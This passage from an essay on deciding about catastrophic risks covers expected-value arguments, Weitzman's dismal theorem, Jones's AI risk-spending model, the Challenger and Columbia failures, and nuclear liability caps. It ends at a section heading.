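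How much this matters for real technologies depends on whose lives count. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, and each death counts equally, no loss can exceed 8 billion deaths. Someone who followed expected value would then never accept one certain death to remove a chance of extinction smaller than 1 in 8 billion. If everyone who might ever live also counts, the possible loss may be millions of times larger, so the same person would accept a certain death to remove much smaller chances.

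### An infinite expected loss

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change might have an infinite expected cost even though each possible outcome has a finite cost. He called this result, which requires two assumptions, the dismal theorem.

The first concerns how much an extra dollar is worth to people as they get poorer. In a standard economic model, that dollar is worth C^(−η), where C is consumption (set to 1 today) and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone who has half as much to spend. Its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

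The second is that the chance of extreme losses falls too slowly as the losses get bigger, which is what a heavy tail means here. Weitzman expected this because scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they are unsure of the spread of possible responses as well as the average. Allowing for doubt about the spread raises the estimated chance of extreme responses.

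A simplified example shows how the assumptions work together. Suppose the chance of losing nine-tenths of consumption is 1 in 1,000, and each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely:

| Consumption left | Chance | Worth of an extra dollar (η = 2) | Chance × worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
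| 1/10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100 |

Each row contributes ten times as much as the one above, so the total grows without limit. An economist who believed these numbers would give up almost anything today to leave one more dollar for the worst futures. If each fall were instead a thousandth as likely as the last, each row would contribute less than the one above, and the total would be finite.

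Weitzman suggested capping the loss at some value placed on the survival of civilisation, rather than spending an infinite amount, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap. He took the theorem as a warning that when the tail is heavy, cost-benefit analysis can give almost any answer, depending on an assumption that an analyst may have made for convenience.

William Nordhaus, whose climate models were among those Weitzman was questioning, replied that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The preferences it assumes would lead people to pay any amount of money to avoid the slightest chance of having nothing, but real people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits. Nordhaus also pointed out that the argument applies to other risks too. Asteroids, engineered germs and rogue machines could all have heavy tails, and nobody can spend everything on each of them. When he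 tried extreme assumptions in his own model, collapse occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, damage was severe and governments failed to respond.

The criticism about preferences seems right. With η at 2, the standard formula makes life on almost no consumption infinitely bad, and so worse than extinction. The infinity disappears if we give extinction a finite value and treat no outcome as worse. Weitzman's warning still applies, because most of a finite total can come from the rows of the table we know least about.

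### Precautions with risks of their own

The precautionary principle is an attempt to decide without such totals. A weak version appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Hardly anyone objects to that, since people insure their houses without being certain of a fire. Stronger versions would ban an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

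Sunstein objects that the strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including the precautions. A country that closes its reactors may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution and warms the climate. A regulator who delays a drug until its safety is beyond doubt leaves patients untreated. If any possible harm is enough to rule out an action, the regulator may neither approve the drug nor withhold it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, often the risks of leaving things as they are.

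He would keep two narrower principles, which he developed in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). For irreversible harm, he thinks it is worth paying extra to keep options open until people know more. He admits that "irreversible" must be used carefully, because every death is irreversible and so is spending on a sea wall. For catastrophic harm, he wants regulators to take the expected loss seriously even when the probability is low, and often to add a margin, just as householders pay more for insurance than they get back on average. In both cases, regulators must count what the precaution costs and any catastrophe it might cause.

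This largely returns to expected value, and differs from it most when nobody can give a probability. In that case, Sunstein considers the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The minimax rule in the Basel study is the same idea.

Suppose a new technology will either do no harm or cause $1 trillion of damage, and $10 billion would make it safe. A government that follows maximin would pay the $10 billion whatever the chance of damage, while one that maximizes expected value would pay only if the chance is above 1%. When people have no idea whether the chance is 0.01% or 10%, spending $10 billion to rule out a loss a hundred times larger seems sensible.

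But a government following maximin would also pay $900 billion for safety, even though that is more than the expected loss unless the damage is at least 90% likely. The economist John Harsanyi similarly objected in the 1970s that someone in New York who followed the rule would turn down a much better job in Chicago because the plane might crash. Sunstein also notes that complete ignorance is rare. Experts who can't give a single probability can often give a range, and ignoring that range makes a worse decision more likely.

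So he defends maximin only in special cases, where the worst outcome is catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities, and eliminating the danger costs relatively little. Even then, maximin doesn't help when both options have the same worst outcome. For example, scattering particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth might cause a catastrophe, but so might failing to cool it.

### What a year's delay is worth

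Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm can be put into numbers. Suppose a technology would bring a benefit of 100 if introduced now, or 90 if introduced after a year of study. With probability q, it has a hidden flaw and would instead bring no benefit and cause an irreversible loss of 1,000. The study would reveal any flaw, and the developers would then abandon the project with no further loss.

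- Acting now is worth 100 × (1 − q) − 1,000 × q on average.
- Waiting is worth 90 × (1 − q).

Acting now and waiting are worth the same when q, the chance of a flaw, is 1/101, or just under 1%. At 0.1%, acting now is worth about 99 and waiting about 90. At 5%, acting now is worth 45 and waiting 85.5. Acting now still has a positive expected value at 5%, so an analyst who compared it only with never going ahead would recommend it and miss the better option of waiting.

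The advantage of waiting depends on how much the developers can learn by waiting and how much damage they can undo. If the study would catch only half of all flaws, waiting is better once q, the chance of a flaw, passes about 2%. If the study would find nothing, waiting is never better, however dangerous the technology, because the same risk remains a year later and the benefit is smaller. If the developers could repair the damage for 50 instead of losing 1,000, they should wait only when q is above about 17%.

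A regulator who asks for a delay should therefore be able to say what we will learn from it. The calculation also assumes that nothing bad happens in the meantime. Delaying a vaccine by a year leads to deaths, which should be counted in the 10 lost by waiting.

When the chance of catastrophe is very small, delay is worthwhile only if the possible loss is enormous. If the cost of waiting is still 10 and the chance is 1 in 1,000,000, the loss would have to exceed about 10 million, or 100,000 times the whole benefit. Extinction might well be that bad. Using a fuller economic model, Acemoglu and Lensman found in 2024 that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible.

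### Posner's case and its weakest link

The judge Richard Posner thought governments did far too little about such dangers. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he considered asteroids, abrupt climate change, engineered pandemics and particle accelerators. He argued that the risks were greater than people supposed and growing, because more and more people could use powerful technology while social controls lagged behind. He blamed the neglect partly on the lack of a record of such disasters.

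Posner wanted economics to inform these decisions without dictating them. One of his methods was inverse cost-benefit analysis, which works backwards from what a government already spends. Suppose the world could remove a danger that might kill everyone by spending $10 million a year, and did so. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, that would be the right amount only if the yearly chance of disaster were about 1 in 11 billion. Officials who think the chance is higher can't defend the budget on cost alone. They would have to reject the valuation or argue that more money wouldn't help.

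The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reviewed Posner's book in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), published in Issues in Science and Technology. He admired its approach but called one part of the argument its weakest link. Posner claimed that society does too little about some risks and too much about others, and Fischhoff asked how he could know this if nobody knows how big the risks are. Fischhoff thought Posner passed over this question quickly and spent more effort on how much to pay once people had decided a threat was real. He was also uneasy that Posner, when drawing on psychology, often gave equal standing to sources of very different quality.

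The objection limits what inverse analysis can show. The method can show that a budget makes sense only if the probability of disaster is absurdly low, which is useful when the evidence at least rules out a probability that low. It can't rank an engineered pandemic above an accelerator accident when the plausible probabilities of each span several orders of magnitude. Posner could fairly reply that deciding to spend nothing also implies a view about the odds.

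### Jones's calculation for AI

Economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) is the most developed recent attempt to put a price on an extinction risk. Jones asks what people should pay to protect only themselves, giving no weight to future generations. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year of national output per person.

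His main case assumes a single 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of consumption today. Ten years on, when the person is older, and with a small discount for the delay, it is worth about 120. The removable risk therefore costs:

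1% × 1/2 × 120 = 0.6 of a year's GDP

Jones then shows that spending is worthwhile only if this number, multiplied by the effectiveness of a year's GDP (1/2) and the number of years of spending (10), is more than 1. Here the product is 3. Solving for the best amount gives 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

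| Change from the main case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 0.1% | 0 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra population of today's size | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and almost always zero in the rest.

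Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He grants that hardly anyone thinks 4% was exactly the right amount, but the comparison shows that a rich country will accept losses of that size when it believes the danger is real.

The effectiveness of spending is the least certain number in the model. Nobody has evidence that a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or that researchers could usefully spend even 1% of GDP. The formula also makes the first dollars barely more effective than later ones. In the main case, 1% of a year's GDP removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk. Real safety work might begin with a few cheap and very effective measures, so cheap precautions may be worth taking even when the model's optimal spending is zero.

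The calculation does not support spending on very remote chances. At a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, the product is only 0.0003, and it has to exceed 1 to justify spending. Jones's large figures come from assuming a risk of around 1%, and whether the risk is that high is a separate dispute.

In a set of slides, Jones (2025) also asks how much risk people should accept in exchange for AI's benefits. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Under one common assumption about risk aversion, people would accept a 33% chance of extinction. If they care less about extra consumption once they are rich, the limit falls to 2% or lower. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even these more cautious people would accept about 25%. Dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are equally bad to someone who counts only their own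 survival, but not to anyone who cares whether humanity continues.

### Facts and values

Jones's assumptions about the size of the risk, the share of it that spending can remove and the time available concern questions of fact, even if nobody can answer them yet. Whether future people count is an ethical question that no experiment on AI will answer. Giving future people a modest weight instead of none nearly doubles the best amount to spend, a bigger effect than doubling the risk has.

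The other disagreements also divide into questions of fact and questions of value. Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed partly about the climate, where more data would help, and partly about how bad it is to be left with almost nothing. The case for a delay depends on the factual question of whether it would reveal a flaw, and on a value judgment about how to compare patients who go untreated this year with people a later accident might kill. Fischhoff's complaint about Posner was entirely about missing facts.

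The dispute over ignoring small probabilities, by contrast, is about how it is reasonable to act on a small chance. Monton and a defender of expected value could agree on every probability and on the worth of every life, and still disagree about whether to spend anything on the 1 in 1,000,000 technology. The work of Beckstead and Thomas suggests that neither side can win by finding a rule without unwelcome results.

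Asking people what probability would change their minds usually shows whether better analysis could resolve their disagreement. An official who dismisses a risk may believe the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 but be willing to act at 1 in 10,000, in which case a better estimate could change the decision. A better estimate wouldn't satisfy a campaigner who rejects any probability above zero.

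## How organisations lose or discount warnings

A decision rule does not help if the people applying it never hear about the danger, or hear about it so often that it seems normal. On the evening before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch. The launch director and the two senior officials above him in the launch chain later testified that nobody had told them about this advice.

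### Damage that became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings in every joint, the second as a backup, to keep hot gas from escaping. The designers packed putty in front of the rings and expected it to keep the gas from ever touching them. They also expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the joint tighter, but in a 1977 test it bent the joint open. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable, but Thiokol disagreed and the design stayed.

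The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced what happened once the Shuttle began to fly:

| Date | What engineers learned | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | Left it out of the review for the next flight |
| 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint had bent | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
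| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in both boosters | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and accepted it |
| January 1985 | Gas had got past four main rings on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C) | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 flight | One main ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its backup was damaged too | Imposed a formal bar on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

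Many managers went on believing the backup would usually work. In February 1985, more than two years after the reclassification, NASA's top-level review still accepted the damage partly because of "redundancy".

The same review shows how a warning can lose detail as it moves up an organisation. After the cold flight in January, managers at Marshall learned from an 18-page briefing that low temperature had made leakage more likely. By the time the issue reached NASA headquarters, it filled one page that did not mention temperature. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, if people at each level leave out details they think aren't worth the next level's time.

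A test meant to catch faulty seals made the damage worse. Technicians pumped air between the two rings, which could blow holes in the putty and let jets of hot gas reach the main ring at ignition. As they raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage or leakage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because a weaker test could miss a ring that wasn't sealing.

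In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although a team was still looking for a repair. When the Commission asked the engineer who had drafted the request why he had done so, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's records listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, said this entry was a mistake.

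### A crack a third of the way through

Managers accepted the damage because they thought they had a wide safety margin. Mulloy told the Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst erosion seen in the joints between segments was 0.053 inches, a factor of about two and a half. Dividing instead by the worst erosion that Thiokol predicted, 0.090 inches, gives a factor of 1.4. In the earlier reviews the margin over that prediction was only about 5%, because tests had then gone only as far as 0.095 inches.

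Officials also spoke of a "safety factor of three", because gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment. Feynman objected that this misused the term. A bridge has a safety factor of three if it is designed to hold three times its expected load. If an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The rings were not supposed to erode either, so the erosion showed that nobody fully understood the joint.

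Feynman noted that the erosion formula was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the fitted value. Where the formula gave 0.090 inches, actual erosion of 0.180 inches would therefore have been unsurprising. The nozzle ring lost nearly that much, 0.171 inches. Mulloy attributed this to the ring never having sealed, and said the 0.090-inch limit applied only to rings that did. He may have been right about the cause, but managers had been using the limit as a reason to believe that the rings would seal.

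### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 NASA called off a launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). The booster's rubber rings had to seal in a fraction of a second, but cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

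That evening Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April.

Much of the argument concerned two earlier flights. Gas had leaked past a ring on the 53°F flight, but also on one at 75°F, so several people concluded that temperature made no difference. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the boosters, said the colder flight had left far more soot, but he couldn't quantify his concern when someone asked him to.

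The Commission found that participants had looked only at flights with damage. The full record, including undamaged flights, shows damage in the joints between segments on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature were irrelevant, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest.

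The higher air-test pressure could explain some of this, since all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it. But six of the 15 flights after the change had damage, and if temperature had no effect, the chance that those six would include the four coldest is still only about 1 in 90. These figures somewhat overstate the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm flights comes from the same data. Even so, anyone on the call could have worked them out from records that NASA already had.

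Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend launching. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

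Lund told the Commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly. That night he had found himself trying to prove that the booster would fail, and he couldn't. Nobody can meet that standard for an unlikely disaster. An engineer who thinks a launch has a 10% chance of killing the crew can't prove that it will fail, because it probably won't.

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and his superior telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the Shuttle programme, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. They didn't mention the O-rings, because Mulloy considered that issue settled at his own level. In the morning an inspection team measured about 8°F (−13°C) near the base of the right booster, whose seal failed a few hours later. The team did not report the reading because no launch rule covered surface temperature.

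### Cheating or conformity?

Many people concluded that managers had knowingly taken a dangerous risk to keep to their schedule. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the official inquiry reached a slightly milder conclusion, that managers knew or should have known about the hazard but failed to tell senior officials or act quickly. The inquiry also concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their advice at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

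In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how mistakes she found in the documentary record turned her study of the Challenger launch into a revisionist account. In her 1996 book on the launch, she had used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which engineers came to accept damage. It begins when something unexpected happens and engineers analyse it, find a reason to think it tolerable, and set a limit on how much they will accept. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm the analysis, and people then compare new damage with the accepted damage instead of with the original design.

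An accident of timing made this easier. The worst erosion ever found in the joints between segments occurred on the second flight, so all later erosion there fell within past experience.

Several pieces of evidence favour Vaughan's explanation. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (2021), the NASA engineer Harry Jones summarises her finding that actions widely seen as rule-breaking had followed the rules, because a waiver was a formal decision based on a risk assessment. Engineers also took part in the early acceptance, and Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying as long as conditions stayed within past experience. NASA had scrubbed a launch for wind only the day before, so its managers were willing to delay when a rule required it. A manager who expected the seal to fail would also have had far more to lose from a disaster than from a late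 launch.

Other evidence points to pressure. Thiokol needed NASA's business, and Lund said he had to prove danger, contrary to normal practice. Pressure and normalisation are compatible explanations, because pressure can change what people believe as well as what they are willing to do. Normalisation better explains why NASA was still flying with the joint in 1986, while pressure helps explain why the warning failed that night.

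### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, replaced managers and created a safety office that reported to the head of the agency. If particular managers had been the main problem, these changes should have largely solved it.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven people aboard died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on many earlier flights, although the design requirements did not allow it, and that NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get photographs of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The engineers again had to prove that something was unsafe. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email objecting strongly to the decision but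 never sent it.

Different managers had made a similar mistake about a different part, as Vaughan's explanation predicts. But NASA was also under schedule pressure again, because it was trying to complete a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. The board's agreement with Vaughan isn't fully independent support either, since she testified to the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. However, the record of foam strikes and refused photographs doesn't depend on her theory.

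### How people read a near miss

In a study published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge a fictional manager who had rushed an unmanned spacecraft to launch without properly checking a possible flaw. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused trouble and the spacecraft was lost. In a third, the same trouble occurred but the spacecraft survived by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and much more highly than the one who lost the spacecraft.

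That resembles the outcome bias found in medical decisions, but Dillon and Tinsley also showed that near misses affected what people chose to do next. Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Those who learned that earlier rovers had survived similar storms by luck were more willing to drive. In later work with Matthew Cronin on hurricanes, people who read about past near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance or evacuate. The effect on evacuation persisted when the researchers told people the probability of damage and varied it.

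A safe outcome can be real evidence that a danger is small, so it isn't always a mistake to relax. But that evidence can be weak. Suppose a joint is either sound or badly designed. A sound joint suffers harmless damage on 1% of flights. A badly designed one suffers damage on 30% of flights, and a tenth of those cases end in disaster. Damage without disaster therefore occurs on 1% of flights with a sound joint and 27% with a bad one, which makes a near miss 27 times as likely if the design is bad. Damage of any kind is 30 times as likely, so the safe landing hardly weakens the warning.

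In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found a way to reverse the effect. People took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but more when the description emphasised how one almost had. This held for choices about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, though the choices were hypothetical and nobody's career depended on them. Still, it suggests that an incident report should describe what would have happened if one lucky circumstance had been different, as well as record that nobody was hurt.

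### Refusing to calculate

Managers can also avoid alarming probabilities by preventing anyone from calculating them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), NASA paid General Electric during the Apollo programme to estimate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back. The answer was below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that publishing such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and disbanded the effort. The story comes from Haggai Cohen, a former deputy chief engineer, who recalled it years later.

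If the estimate was below 5%, it was far too pessimistic about the missions that flew. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded, and the odds of that would be about one in ten million if each had a 5% chance. Will Willoughby, who headed reliability and safety for Apollo, had some reason to trust careful design over statistics. But an engineer who disagrees with an estimate can look for the faulty step in it. NASA instead chose not to use reliability numbers in designing the Shuttle, and it didn't keep records of how long many parts had been in use. It then lacked the data to calculate the risk when somebody wanted to.

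A plan to launch plutonium on the Shuttle forced NASA to estimate how often the boosters would fail. Other solid-fuel rockets had failed between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34, but a committee set that record aside because it expected newer rockets to be better. It assumed 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. Even after Challenger, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, treated a goal as an estimate when he defended the notorious figure of 1 in 100,000 partly by saying that it was "our design objective".

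Harry Jones argues that NASA's decision to drop numerical risk analysis during Apollo was the fundamental cause of the Challenger disaster. Without risk numbers, he says, designers put the crew beside the rockets instead of above them and left out an escape system. His argument is plausible but overstated. Congress and the White House were also pressing for a cheap vehicle, so designers might have made the same choices even with a worrying estimate. Outside analysts gave NASA such an estimate in 1983, and it kept flying the shuttle. NASA resumed risk analysis after Challenger, but this did not prevent the loss of Columbia.

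### Calculating and carrying on

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered automatic software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Within weeks, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculated that if the software wasn't corrected, there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later revealed this estimate, in which the FAA assumed that 99 flight crews in 100 would respond correctly to a malfunction.

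The FAA told pilots how to handle the fault and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar malfunction, killing 157 people.

The decision looks less reckless given how soon the FAA expected a repair. Suppose the 15 crashes were spread over 5,000 aircraft flying for 30 years each, or one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. The roughly 300 aircraft then in service flew for about 110 aircraft-years between the two accidents. On these rough figures, the chance of a second crash in that time was about 1%. An official could have accepted that risk, though it is high by airline standards.

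The bigger problem was the assumption about pilots. By the end of November, investigators had reported that another crew had faced the same malfunction on the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash and had landed safely. One of the two crews known to have faced it had therefore lost the aircraft. If 99 crews in 100 could cope, the chance of either crew losing the aircraft was only about 2%. The FAA could reply that its new instructions would help later crews, but it had little evidence of how much.

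The flight before the crash was also a near miss. The pilots wrote up some of the faults but not everything that had happened, and mechanics returned the aircraft to service.

### Independence and fixed limits

Both Shuttle inquiries recommended that people outside the programme oversee its safety. The argument is that a manager responsible for cost, schedule and safety will trade one against another. But independent overseers have a mixed record. Harry Jones notes that at the time of the Columbia disaster, NASA's safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they checked. The FAA is legally independent of Boeing, though it had delegated much of the work of certifying the MAX to Boeing employees. Independence seems most useful when overseers have their own money and technical staff, and the power to stop a flight.

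IEEE Spectrum also concluded from Challenger that some launch limits should be impossible to waive. The best evidence comes from the launch director, Gene Thomas, who told the Commission that NASA would not have launched if the official launch criteria had included a 53°F limit. The six waivers before Challenger show that an ordinary limit may achieve little. But Thomas's testimony concerns one launch and was given after the disaster, and a fixed limit works only for a danger that somebody has already identified. It would not have helped with Columbia unless someone had also set a limit on foam.

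### Reporting and dissent

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, which gives pilots some protection from penalties when they report an unintentional mistake. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that the airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. Organisations that collect reports therefore also need to recognise which ones matter.

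A rise in reports can be a good sign. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units and expected the better-led teams to make fewer. Those teams recorded more, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes. Eight units are too few to prove much, but the finding is a reason not to reward managers for low incident counts.

People who are free to disagree may still stay silent. Hardy thought everyone on the Challenger call had been free to speak, but the engineers who had argued for hours said nothing when asked for objections at the end. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, had come to believe months earlier that the company should stop shipping boosters, but he had not told anyone who could stop the shipments. Organisations can ask each engineer in turn for a recommendation and send any dissent to the person making the final decision. They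 can also protect dissenters afterwards. Thiokol moved Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, to other duties after they testified, and reversed that decision only when members of Congress objected.

### The price of false alarms

Managers often discount warnings because most warnings turn out to be wrong. Mulloy said that he and his colleagues dealt with many problems without reporting them to their superiors. The Shuttle would rarely have flown if any worried engineer could have grounded it.

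But when the possible loss is large enough, it can be right to act on warnings that are nearly always wrong. IEEE Spectrum valued Challenger at $3 billion. If delaying the launch by a day had cost $1 million, waiting would have been worthwhile whenever the cold added more than 1 in 3,000 to the chance of losing the vehicle, even without counting the crew. At that threshold, 2,999 of every 3,000 delays would be unnecessary, but on average their total cost would equal the value of the one Shuttle saved.

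This calculation omits the effect of false alarms on people's trust. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. People in a company may likewise come to distrust an engineer who objects to every launch.

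It is worth working out how many false alarms a proposed rule would really cause. A ban on launching below 53°F would have delayed none of the 24 flights before the Challenger accident, and a ban below 65°F would have delayed four. Mulloy worried about waiting until April, but in the first call that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

When managers receive a warning, they can often pay for a quick check before deciding whether to stop or carry on. If the warning is false, the check costs much less than a cancelled flight. Columbia's engineers, for example, were asking only for photographs.

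## Why markets, voters and governments underprepare

A company can calculate a risk correctly and still do too little about it, because other people would bear most of the loss. Elected officials have a similarly weak incentive to prepare when the disaster will probably come after they leave office.

### A gamble with other people's losses

Suppose a chemical company with $100 million in assets runs a plant that earns $8 million a year. Each year the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. Safeguards costing $2 million a year would cut that chance to 1 in 5,000. Everyone involved knows these figures.

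After an accident, the company would pay out its $100 million and go bankrupt. Its owners have limited liability, which means that courts can't make them pay the rest out of their own pockets, so the victims would lose $9.9 billion. These are the yearly averages, in millions of dollars:

| | Profit | Owners' expected loss | Victims' expected loss | Net gain to owners | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
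| Without safeguards | 8 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 7.9 | −2 |
| With safeguards | 6 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 5.98 | 4 |

The plant is worth running only with the safeguards, but installing them would leave the owners almost $2 million a year worse off. The owners already estimate the risk correctly, so a better estimate wouldn't persuade them to install the safeguards.

Competition makes this worse. A rival that skips the safeguards can charge less, and it has a 95% chance of operating for 50 years without an accident. Customers and investors may well conclude that it is better run.

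If the law made the company buy insurance for the full $10 billion, an insurer charging the expected damage would set the premium at $10 million a year without safeguards and $2 million with them. The owners would then lose $2 million a year without safeguards and gain $4 million with them, so they would install the safeguards. But this works only if the insurer knows the odds and can pay out $10 billion.

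### The nuclear liability cap

In the 1950s insurers were unwilling to take on the full risk of nuclear power. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* gives two reasons, and argues that they also apply to research on dangerous germs. The possible losses are too large for even the biggest insurers, and the market is so small that working out the risk might cost more than the business would earn.

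Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957. It limited what each plant owner could have to pay after an accident, and NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the limit with encouraging private investment in reactors. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains where the money would now come from:

- The plant's own private insurance would pay the first $500 million.
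- The owners of all 95 large commercial reactors would then share the remaining cost equally, up to $165.9 million per reactor, or about $15.8 billion in total.

The US Price-Anderson Act caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at one reactor at about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any damage above that. In exchange for the cap, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radioactivity. Congress has extended the Act to cover reactors licensed up to the end of 2065.

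Supporters say victims would be sure of compensation and might get it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. The chemical company's victims could collect only $100 million, because that was all the company had. Most utilities couldn't pay $16 billion either, so the shared fund may give victims more than unlimited liability would. The largest claims so far, after Three Mile Island, came to about $71 million, well within the plant's own insurance.

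Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. Damage from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion, but the cap for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

The size of the subsidy depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If an accident at one reactor did $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion would be above the cap. The subsidy is worth about $7.4 million per reactor per year if the annual chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000, but about $74,000 if the chance is 1 in 1,000,000.

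Sharing the cost also changes owners' incentives. An owner whose reactor melts down pays the same $165.9 million as every other owner, about 1% of the total, which is a weak deterrent on its own. But that owner would also lose a reactor worth billions, and all the others have a financial reason to care how it runs its plants. American utilities set up a body to inspect each other's plants in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. The shared fund may have been one motive, and fear of tighter regulation was probably another.

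### Voters and the reward for relief

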